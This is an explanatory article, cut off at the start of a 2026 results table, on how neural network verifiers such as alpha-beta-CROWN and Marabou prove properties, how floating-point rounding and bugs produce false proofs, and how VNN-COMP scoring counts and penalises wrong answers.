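# Reliability and scalability in neural network verifiers: how wrong answers arise and how answers can be checked

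## What a verifier decides, and why its two answers are not equally easy to trust

Neural network verification tries to prove, by program, that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Its oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In a prototype of that system, 45 small networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that no number of tests can rule out faults in a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault can lie between the tested points. A verifier is a program that tries to settle whether the network behaves as required at all the points at once. Verifiers are themselves large programs, and the fastest of them compute with rounded numbers, so a verifier can report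 a proof where none exists.

### Networks, queries and answers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, its bias. Neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output, then apply an activation function to the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU's phase is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Fixing the phase of every ReLU turns the whole network into a linear formula. Verification is difficult because the phases are not known in advance.

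A query consists of a network f, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) frame the question as whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. One ACAS Xu property, for instance, requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers work on the negation, looking for a counterexample, which is an x that meets P while f(x) breaks Q. The answer sat (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and unsat means that none does. This convention tends to confuse newcomers, because unsat is the answer that means the property holds.

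In practice a query also has a time limit, and a verifier may give up or run out of time without reaching either answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this format, which the field's annual competition uses. One file contains the network in ONNX format, and another describes a counterexample in a language called VNN-LIB. The verifier's answer applies only to those two files. If the translation into ONNX changed the network, or if somebody negated the property wrongly when writing the VNN-LIB file, even a flawless proof may not show that the original network has the intended property.

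The standard property is local robustness. A network is robust at an input x₀, such as an image, that it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every input in a small box around x₀. The box contains all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network with five box sizes. Around the first point, their verifier found counterexamples at ε = 0.05 and above and proved that there were none at 0.025 and below. Around the fifth, it answered unsat for every box, taking 6 seconds for the smallest and four hours for the largest.

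A verifier is sound if it never answers unsat when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Either property is of little use alone, since a program that always gives up is sound, and a program that always answers unsat settles every query. A verifier that is sound in theory may also not be sound in practice. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) stress in *SoundnessBench* that a rigorously designed verifier can still have bugs in its code.

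### One answer can be run, the other cannot

When a verifier answers sat, it can print the counterexample. Anybody can then confirm that the input lies in the allowed set, run the network on it and check the output. If the counterexample is real, the answer is right, even if the verifier is badly broken. VNN-COMP bases its rules on this. When two tools disagree, the one that answered sat has to prove its answer, and the organisers run its counterexample through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. One run settles the matter unless the input is extremely close to the boundary. Because ONNX Runtime also rounds, such an input may pass or fail depending on numerical details, as Ladner and colleagues concede.

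An unsat answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so running the network cannot confirm it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that verifiers typically provide no witness that the answer is correct. Failing to find a counterexample is only weak evidence for it, especially because many verifiers begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search for a violating input, and start the more computationally demanding proof only if the attack fails. Easy searching has therefore already found nothing on the queries that reach the proof stage. As Zhou and colleagues explain, a false unsat on such a query can go unnoticed.

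A false unsat is also more serious than a false sat. A false sat wastes some of an engineer's time on a harmless input, whereas a false unsat can lead to a faulty network being certified and put into service.

### How hard the question is

Complexity theory has a version of this asymmetry. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every yes has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a query has a counterexample is in NP. It is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

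Katz and colleagues first argued this for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, the original argument guessed an input and ran the network on it, but didn't show that a suitable input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase of every ReLU. This leaves a linear program, a set of linear constraints on real numbers, which can be solved in polynomial time.

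The other half requires turning any instance of 3-SAT into a query. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three conditions to hold. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) represents a clause, since it equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. Network inputs are real numbers, however, so they must be constrained to be exactly 0 or 1. The gadget that Katz and colleagues built for this purpose also accepted every value in between. Its replacement, ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

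Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, though it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds a little random noise to every weight and bias and proves that, under a standard assumption, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network perturbed this way. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so it does not establish that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

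The complementary question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies it as the question complete verifiers certify. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which few theorists expect, some correct unsat answers have no short proof of any kind.

The simplest way to estimate running time is to count cases. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network. Many combinations never occur. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of linear pieces of a network at most on the order of w^((ℓ−1)d), where w is the number of neurons per hidden layer, ℓ the number of layers and d the number of inputs. That is manageable for a shallow network with two inputs but not for one that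 reads images. The paper's argument that no method could do much better than listing the pieces relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI, and Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, confirmed a running time for 3-SAT low enough to overturn the hypothesis. The new algorithm is subexponential but still not polynomial, as Root.cz reported in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, so the NP-completeness result still matters. Nobody has a verifier that answers every query in polynomial time, and finding one would prove P = NP.

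Typical queries are easier than the worst ones. Katz and colleagues proved one property on 41 ACAS Xu networks with about 1.5 million case splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The proofs still took about 110 hours of computing, and the verifier timed out on four more networks.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take one input x between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). Katz and colleagues use this little network as their own worked example, because a₁ − a₂ always equals x. Consider two properties:

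- Property A: a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.5
- Property B: a₁ − a₂ − x ≤ 0.25

Both are true, because a₁ + a₂ is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, and a₁ − a₂ − x is always exactly 0. The correct answer to both queries is therefore unsat, but a verifier has to reach that answer by mechanical steps.

Interval arithmetic needs the least computation because it keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. It is the simplest form of bound propagation, which computes limits on every neuron layer by layer. Since x lies in [−1, 1], each neuron lies in [0, 1], and the sum is at most 2. That is above 1.5, so A remains undecided. The bound is true but too loose, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time for the sum to reach 2. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track how the two neurons are related.

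A tighter method comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Then its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the three lines enclose a triangle. This is a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every input-output pair the neuron can produce and some it cannot. With l = −1 and u = 1, it gives a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and a₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and leaves a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1. Whatever holds throughout the relaxation holds for the network, so this proves A. A reader can recheck the step knowing only which inequalities to add and what to multiply each by, which is the idea behind a Farkas certificate.

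The triangle relaxation fails on B. At x = 0 it permits a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0, which makes a₁ − a₂ − x equal to 0.5, twice the limit. This is not a counterexample, because running the real network at that input gives 0 for both neurons. But 0.5 is the best upper bound the relaxation can give, so a verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown". The triangle is already the tightest convex shape for each neuron on its own. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found the same limitation in larger networks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve relaxations of this kind exactly for image classifiers, but could prove little more with the optimal bounds than with faster approximations.

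The verifier can settle the query by splitting the input range at x = 0. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron is active and the second inactive, so a₁ = x, a₂ = 0, and the expression is x − 0 − x = 0. For x in [−1, 0], the first is inactive and the second active, so a₁ = 0, a₂ = −x, and the expression is 0 + x − x = 0. The two halves cover every allowed input and neither contains a counterexample, so the answer is unsat. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier splits a query into cases, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. Here one split fixes the phase of both ReLUs. In larger networks, a verifier often splits on the phase of a hidden neuron instead of on the input.

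The bounding method still matters after the split. Interval arithmetic treats the x inside a₁ and the x in the last term as unrelated, so its bound on each half is no lower than 1. It needs eight pieces of width 0.25 to prove B, while the linear formulas needed two. If a bug or a rounding error makes even one bound too low, the verifier may discard a piece that contains a counterexample.

### The main families of verifier

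SMT-based (satisfiability modulo theories) verifiers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou combine logical case analysis with Simplex, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, and split on a ReLU only when necessary. Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU's phase with a variable that can only be 0 or 1, then passes the whole query to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. Abstract interpretation works through the network layer by layer, enclosing all reachable values in a simple shape. Such methods are quick but incomplete on their own; *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites DeepPoly as a leading example. Bound propagation with branch and bound quickly computes linear bounds for many cases at once, usually on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which took first place at VNN-COMP 2026, uses this method.

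The families overlap. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of branch and bound, and α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

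## How verifiers became fast, and what each step gave up

In 2017 Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove a single property on 41 of the ACAS Xu networks. At VNN-COMP 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query, according to Ladner and colleagues. Better hardware explains some of this, but developers also redesigned their verifiers to use it. Cordeiro and colleagues write that efficient algorithms and tools have been the field's main priority so far. Most of the changes that made verifiers faster also added something that has to be correct before an unsat answer can be trusted. α,β-CROWN is a good example because it uses nearly all of these changes.

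### One query through α,β-CROWN

Take Property B again: a₁ − a₂ − x ≤ 0.25 for every x between −1 and 1, where a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x). α,β-CROWN first turns the query into a function F that has to be positive on the whole input box, here

F(x) = 0.25 − a₁ + a₂ + x.

The true value of F is 0.25 everywhere. To answer unsat, the verifier must compute a lower bound on F above 0. A mistake in this translation, such as a wrong sign, would make every later step prove the wrong statement.

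*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of steps. The verifier begins with an attack called projected gradient descent. It takes a large batch of candidate inputs, moves each one in the direction that lowers F, and moves any that leave the box back inside. If F reaches 0 or less at some candidate, the verifier returns sat and stops. Here the attack finds no such candidate. A broken attack can't cause a false unsat on its own, because a failed attack only sends the query on to the next step.

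However, a good attack can leave the later steps almost untested. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, and the attack settled every sat query on all four benchmarks before any branching. Nobody would therefore have noticed from these results if the branching code had answered unsat every time.

The next method is bound propagation, in which the verifier works backwards from the output to find a linear function of the inputs that stays below F. It replaces each ReLU with a line below it if the ReLU's output has a positive coefficient, or a line above it if the coefficient is negative. It then rewrites the expression in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

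In the example, a₁ has a negative coefficient, so the verifier uses the top of the triangle, a₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For a₂ it needs a line from below. Any line αz will do, where z is the ReLU's input and α is between 0 and 1, which gives a₂ ≥ −αx. Together these give

F(x) ≥ 0.25 − (x + 1)/2 − αx + x = −0.25 + (0.5 − α)x.

With α = 0, the right-hand side falls to −0.75 at x = −1, so the query stays open.

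A theorem guarantees that such a bound is true, but assumes exact arithmetic and correct limits l and u on the input of every ReLU. In a deep network, the verifier usually obtains those limits by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. If one upper limit in an early layer is too low, the triangle built from it excludes values the neuron can take, and everything computed from that triangle may be wrong.

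Each type of operation also needs its own relaxation, and Li and colleagues list about 40 supported operations. A relaxation can easily be wrong. For the sine function, a straight line joining two points of the curve lies below it between 0 and π but above it between −π and 0. Code that applied the rule for the first range to the second would use an upper bound as a lower one.

The next step, which gives the verifier the α in its name, improves the bound by gradient ascent on α. The lowest value of the bound above is −0.25 − |0.5 − α|. Setting α = 0.5 maximizes this value, raising it from −0.75 to −0.25. In a real network, the verifier adjusts many such parameters together.

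Every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound in real arithmetic, so gradient ascent doesn't have to find the best values. A poor α only makes the bound looser. If z is positive, ReLU(z) equals z, which is at least αz because α is at most 1. If z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0, which is at least αz because αz is then at most 0. The code must keep α in that range, though. With α = 1.1, the supposed lower line would be above the ReLU for every positive z.

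Even with the best α, the lower bound on F in the example is −0.25, the tightest the triangle relaxation allows, so the verifier has to branch. Suppose it splits on the phase of the first ReLU. If that ReLU is active, a₁ equals x and F becomes 0.25 + a₂, so α = 0 gives a lower bound of 0.25. If it is inactive, a₁ is 0 and F is at least 0.25 + (1 − α)x, so α = 1 gives the same bound. Both bounds are above 0, so the answer is unsat. The two cases needed different values of α, which is one reason to optimise α again after each split.

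In larger networks, the verifier often has to include a case's assumption explicitly in the bound, and it uses β to do this. Suppose a case assumes z ≤ 0 for some neuron. The verifier adds βz to F, with β ≥ 0. Because βz is never positive in that case, any lower bound on F + βz is also a lower bound on F. For a case that assumes z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead. Gradient ascent can again choose any nonnegative β, but giving the βz term the wrong sign for a case would make the bound false.

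For problems with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input box instead. One of its rules picks the input i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where aᵢ is the input's coefficient in the linear bound and uᵢ − lᵢ is the width of its range. A bad pick only wastes time, but losing track of a case can make the answer wrong. The algorithm keeps a stack of open cases, removes a case once its bound is above 0, and reports the property as verified when the stack is empty. If an indexing error drops a case from the stack, the final result is the same as if the verifier had proved that case.

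Branching and the steps after it account for a large share of the proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that stops after optimising α, returned unsat 544 times in the main track, compared with 1,982 times for α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that rule out impossible behaviours the relaxation still allows. One of its methods derives them from branch and bound itself. If the verifier has already shown that no counterexample has neurons 3 and 8 both active, for instance, it can require in every remaining case that at most one of them is active. This saves work, but it also means that one false bound can spread. If the first case did contain a counterexample, the new inequality is false, and the verifier may use it to discard other cases too.

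For smaller networks, mixed-integer programming is an optional last resort. Each ReLU gets a phase variable p, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·p and a ≤ z − l(1 − p) then force the ReLU's output a to equal max(0, z), where z is its input. The bounds l and u on z come from the bound propagation described above, so any error in them carries over. The result also depends on the correctness of the solver, Gurobi, a large commercial program with closed source code.

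### What the speed costs

The reasoning so far is about real numbers, but α,β-CROWN computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven and sixteen significant decimal digits respectively. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examined auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds, and reports that numerical errors are "completely ignored" in the arithmetic. It also builds networks that exploit this omission.

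Outward rounding, a well-known safer method, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the true value always stays between them. PyRAT, a verifier based on abstract interpretation, shows the trade-off between soundness and scale. Its developers promise floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but not on the graphics processors they also use to handle large networks. Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding altogether but would be considerably slower.

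Memory is another reason to prefer short numbers. Suppose a verifier stores lower bounds for 10,000 neurons, each as a linear function of 150,528 inputs, the input size of the competition's largest image classifier. That makes about 1.5 billion coefficients, which take up 6 gigabytes in 32-bit form and 12 in 64-bit form. The graphics processor that most teams used in the 2026 competition has 24 gigabytes. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies the memory of a single processor as the practical limit on bound propagation, and adapts two methods from the training of large models to get around it. Dividing the work between processors should allow larger networks, but the code that divides and reassembles the matrices then has to be correct too.

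Much of the speed comes from batching. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, because the calculation for each case has the same form. This makes results harder to reproduce, because floating-point addition can give a different result when the order of the terms changes. Cordeiro and colleagues list parallel execution among the reasons networks don't produce identical numbers on every run, and a verifier that uses the same numerical libraries has the same problem. For most queries the differences are far too small to matter, but when a bound is extremely close to 0, they could change whether the verifier discards a case.

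Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs have a different weakness. They allow each constraint to be broken by a small amount, called a tolerance. This is mostly harmless for unsat answers, because looser constraints only admit extra behaviours. But the solver also stops improving its solution when the remaining gain looks smaller than a tolerance, so the minimum it reports can be slightly higher than the true one. If the true minimum of F is just below 0 and the reported one is just above, the verifier discards a case that contains a counterexample.

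Tuning is a subtler problem, because in theory a sound verifier is sound at every setting. VNN-COMP lets teams supply parameters for their tools, and many teams adjust them for each benchmark. The developers of NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, advertise that it needs no such tuning, unlike many other verifiers. A good competition record is therefore evidence about particular settings on particular networks. Someone with a new network may have to choose other settings and run code that the competition never tested. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for any other purpose, so the program it recommends is not quite the one that was tested.

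Finally, verifiers contain a lot of code. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, say that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines and call bugs "inevitable". Some of that code is there to support many kinds of network. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that developers usually write separate code for ReLU, leaky ReLU and absolute value, although the three are very similar, and describe this work as repetitive and error-prone.

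Developers also keep changing the code to make it faster. The α,β-CROWN team reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that a new framework cut problem size and running time by over 50% for one class of control problems. AI has also made it much quicker to write a verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it came second at VNN-COMP 2026. Vibecheck combines at least six techniques, including its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors, and reviewing that much code by hand is still slow.

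### How much scale is enough

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters, in a synthetic benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet16 queries let only one pixel change, and an image-generation benchmark has networks of up to 68 million parameters but just five inputs. By contrast, the two vision transformers in another benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

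The best evidence that verifiers are still too slow comes from certified training, which trains a network so that its robustness is easier to prove. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Only 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) timed out, but they used about 832 hours of running time without producing an answer.

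The timeouts also make it difficult to say which network is more robust. Two of the six networks differ in width and were both tested on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255. α,β-CROWN proved the narrower one correct and robust on 66.04% of the images and the wider one on 60.28%, but it timed out on 6.58% of the queries for the narrower network and 14.33% for the wider. If all the unresolved queries were unsat, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wider network would be the more robust of the two.

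Language models are a much bigger step. The competition has a language benchmark, safeNLP, but it tests a classifier with 128 hidden neurons. A separate model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for formal fairness certificates, because replacing a word with a synonym can change a model's prediction. In September 2026 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen released *ZonoGPT*, which works towards an abstract domain (a way of enclosing sets of values) for large GPT models.

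*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method of this kind to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to certify that the predicted next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at one perturbation size, but some of its certificates were wrong. Raising the factor to 2 removed every wrong certificate the tests could find and reduced the certified share to 40%. For a smaller model, BERT-tiny, those tests consisted of 2,000 random samples per input and a gradient attack. The factor of 2 worked in 450 tests across the two models, but this does not prove that it always will.

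Some competition tools give up certainty more openly. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has an optional method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation and answers unsat if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

### Whether speed or soundness should come first

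Kaulen argues that better certified training has limited practical value if proving the resulting guarantees takes an unreasonable amount of computing. The team behind CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, similarly complains about queries that take several days. A verifier that times out has guaranteed nothing, however carefully it was written, and the networks small enough for it to handle may not be the ones people want to use.

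Those who put scale first can also argue that bugs are fixable, but a bug that causes false unsat answers can go unfixed for years. David Shriver entered an early verifier called Agate in the 2026 competition, and a last-minute bug made it return invalid counterexamples. He has since fixed it and improved the tests, but that bug affected sat answers, which the organisers check.

Duong and colleagues take the opposite view and call unsound results "UNACCEPTABLE", because the verifier reports that something is safe when it isn't and gives no evidence that anyone could examine. This seems right for certification. After a timeout, engineers know that they still have a problem and can retrain the network or restrict where it operates, but a false proof gives them no reason to do either.

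In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and a timeout scores 0. A team therefore gains on average by answering whenever the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 16, and the penalty applies only if somebody can show that the answer was wrong. This rule may be reasonable for a research competition, but it would be far too lenient for approving an aircraft.

Much of the disagreement is about how the answer will be used. Duong and colleagues suggest using fast verification during development, then switching to settings that produce proofs another program can check more easily. A developer comparing dozens of trial networks can probably tolerate an occasional false unsat. The final network needs a stricter check, and because there is only one, a wait of several days may be acceptable.

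## Wrong answers on record: what the annual verifier competition shows

At VNN-COMP 2026, thirteen verifiers competed on shared benchmarks, using rented machines of equal cost, and the organisers published the results with an error count for each tool. These counts need careful reading because they include faulty counterexamples, which are a nuisance but not a danger, and leave out every false proof that nobody refuted.

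### What an uncaught error is worth

The break-even error rate is 1 in 16 only if the organisers catch every error. An unsat answer that nobody refutes earns 10 points even if it is wrong.

Suppose that a share p of a verifier's unsat answers are false, and that other teams refute a share q of the false ones. A refuted answer loses 150 points and every other answer earns 10, so the average score per answer is

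10(1 − pq) − 150pq = 10 − 160pq.

This is positive as long as p is below 1/(16q). The limit on p is 6.25% if other teams refute every false answer, 12.5% if they refute half, and 62.5% if they refute a tenth. When q is below 1/16, answering unsat gains points on average even if every such answer is false.

The value of q is high on benchmarks where a quick attack finds the counterexamples and close to 0 on those where attacks fail. In the CIFAR100 image benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team kept counterexamples in about 18% of the queries so that unsound results might show up. The proposers of SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench know some or all of the answers in advance, but Ladner and colleagues still list using such answers as ground truth among their ideas for future competitions.

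Few teams are likely to guess on purpose, so the rule matters more for ordinary design decisions. For example, a developer might make the arithmetic safer but slow the verifier down, so that it times out on some queries it used to answer correctly. Each lost answer lowers the score by 10 points, and each caught error that becomes a timeout raises it by 150. The change therefore improves the score only if it prevents more than one caught error for every 15 answers lost. Preventing an error that nobody would have caught can lower the score, because the false answer was earning 10 points.

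### The Marabou case

In 2023 q was effectively 0 for a whole benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a set of robustness queries on two small vision transformers. To make the set challenging, the team removed images that a simple bounding method could prove robust and images for which a strong attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Marabou then reported that it had verified 100% of the benchmark, a result that later turned out to be unsound. According to Zhou and colleagues, no participant could find a counterexample to any of the queries, so the scoring rules gave no grounds for penalizing Marabou.

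Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, trace the error to the step in which Marabou used Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Marabou first computed bounds on the neurons, then encoded the query as constraints that only a counterexample could satisfy. If Gurobi finds no values that satisfy such constraints, it returns "infeasible", and the verifier concludes that the property holds. But Gurobi could return "infeasible" on queries where the researchers expected counterexamples. Vision transformers multiply variables together and use the softmax function, so these constraints were more complicated than the linear ones that describe a ReLU network once its phases are fixed. The explanation does not establish whether the fault was in Gurobi or in the constraints Marabou gave it.

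The competing α,β-CROWN team discovered the problem. Marabou's developers were still investigating it when the 2024 report came out, and they did not enter the vision transformer benchmark that year. Many of the images may well be robust, since a strong attack had failed on them, but Marabou's answers were not good evidence of that. The α,β-CROWN team now warns in its description of the benchmark that unsound verifiers may go undetected.

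### Two error counts for the same answers

While the organisers were preparing the 2025 report, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, first with zero tolerance, so that a counterexample had to violate the property when they ran it, and then with a tolerance that let it miss by up to 0.000001.

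*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* gives both sets of results:

| Verifier | Accepted unsat answers, zero tolerance | Accepted unsat answers, small tolerance | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
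| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The organisers also count missing counterexamples as errors, so the totals mix different faults. But for every verifier, the number of added errors equals the drop in accepted unsat answers, and the number of accepted sat answers did not change. The tolerance therefore turned 433 unsat answers from right to wrong, 382 of them from SobolBox.

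Some of these 433 proofs may have been correct. For example, in the small network from earlier, x lies between −1 and 1 and a₁ + a₂ is the absolute value of x. The sum never exceeds 1, so unsat is the right answer for the property a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.0000005. But at x = 1 the sum is only 0.0000005 below the limit. A checker with a tolerance of 0.000001 would in effect check a slightly different query, accept x = 1 as a counterexample and mark the correct proof wrong.

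However, a borderline counterexample doesn't always mean that the query is borderline. A search that stops as soon as it reaches the limit returns an input that barely violates the property, even if much clearer violations exist nearby. Some of the 433 answers may therefore be false proofs that the zero-tolerance check missed. SobolBox is the most likely source, since its unsat answers are based on sampling. The organisers suggest research into counterexamples that hold on any hardware, which would make it easier to tell false proofs from borderline queries.

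Under zero tolerance, contradictory answers to the same query apparently both earned points. No team's sat count changed, so the teams that supplied the disputed counterexamples must already have been getting credit for them, as were the teams that answered unsat.

### How the ranking absorbs errors

As Wu pointed out, the choice of criterion affected only the order of fifth and sixth place, with nnenum overtaking NNV when the small tolerance replaced zero tolerance. The other tools' scores changed, but their places did not. α,β-CROWN's score rose from 1,566.9 to 1,600.0, the maximum for 16 benchmarks, even though its own answers counted the same both times. Because the organisers rescale every benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, some other tool must have beaten α,β-CROWN on at least one benchmark with the help of answers that were overturned under the small tolerance.

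A verifier can give many wrong answers and lose few points. SobolBox's 382 extra errors lowered its total by only 64.3 points, from 593.3 to 529.0, while NNV's 19 extra errors lowered its total by 99.1. The largest benchmark had 1,080 queries, worth at most 10,800 points before rescaling. Changing a right answer to a wrong one there loses 160 of those points, or about 1.5 after rescaling, and the loss is larger on any smaller benchmark. Even at 1.5 points per error, SobolBox should have lost over 500 points. The only plausible explanation is that the organisers treat a negative score on a benchmark as 0.

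Once a tool's score on a benchmark has fallen to 0, further wrong answers there don't lower it. A bug that affects every query in one benchmark therefore loses a tool at most 100 points out of 1,600. This seems reasonable if the aim is to compare algorithms, because one silly mistake doesn't hide everything else a tool can do. But it also allows a team to finish high in the ranking with dozens of wrong answers.

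SobolBox's results also help test whether the scoring encourages guessing. With zero tolerance, it was wrong on 55 of its 1,494 definite answers, or 3.7%, below the 6.25% limit. Before rescaling, it earned 14,390 points for accepted answers and lost 8,250 for errors. It came last of seven but received credit for more unsat answers than PyRAT, which came third and whose developers promise sound results. The small tolerance raised SobolBox's error rate to 29%, far above the limit.

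### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, so a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the allowed set. They then run the network on it, using a CPU and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output violates the property exactly, the sat answer is correct and any opposing unsat answer is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the sat answer is classed as "correct with tolerance". It earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that answered unsat.

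In the example above, the organisers would reject x = 1.000001 as a counterexample because it lies outside the allowed range, even though the sum there exceeds 1.0000005. They would put x = 1 in the separate class, and a verifier that had correctly answered unsat would keep its points. The rule protects correct proofs from borderline counterexamples, which a tolerance alone could not do.

Opposite answers to the same query can still both earn 10 points, and the margin of 0.0001 is a hundred times wider than the 2025 tolerance. If a real counterexample violates a property by a tiny amount, but rounding in ONNX Runtime puts the output just on the safe side, a verifier that answered unsat is wrong but loses no points. A verifier's own rounding errors are also most likely to matter on queries this close to the boundary, so the rule, which Ladner and colleagues call a compromise, lowers q where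 false proofs are easiest to produce.

The strict check on inputs may also penalise harmless mistakes. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015. If a property limits an input to at most 0.1, a verifier that works in 32-bit arithmetic could return a point at that limit that is about a billionth outside the allowed set.

### The errors of 2026

The 2026 results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries, were as follows:

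| Place | Verifier | Score | Accepted sat answers | Accepted unsat answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
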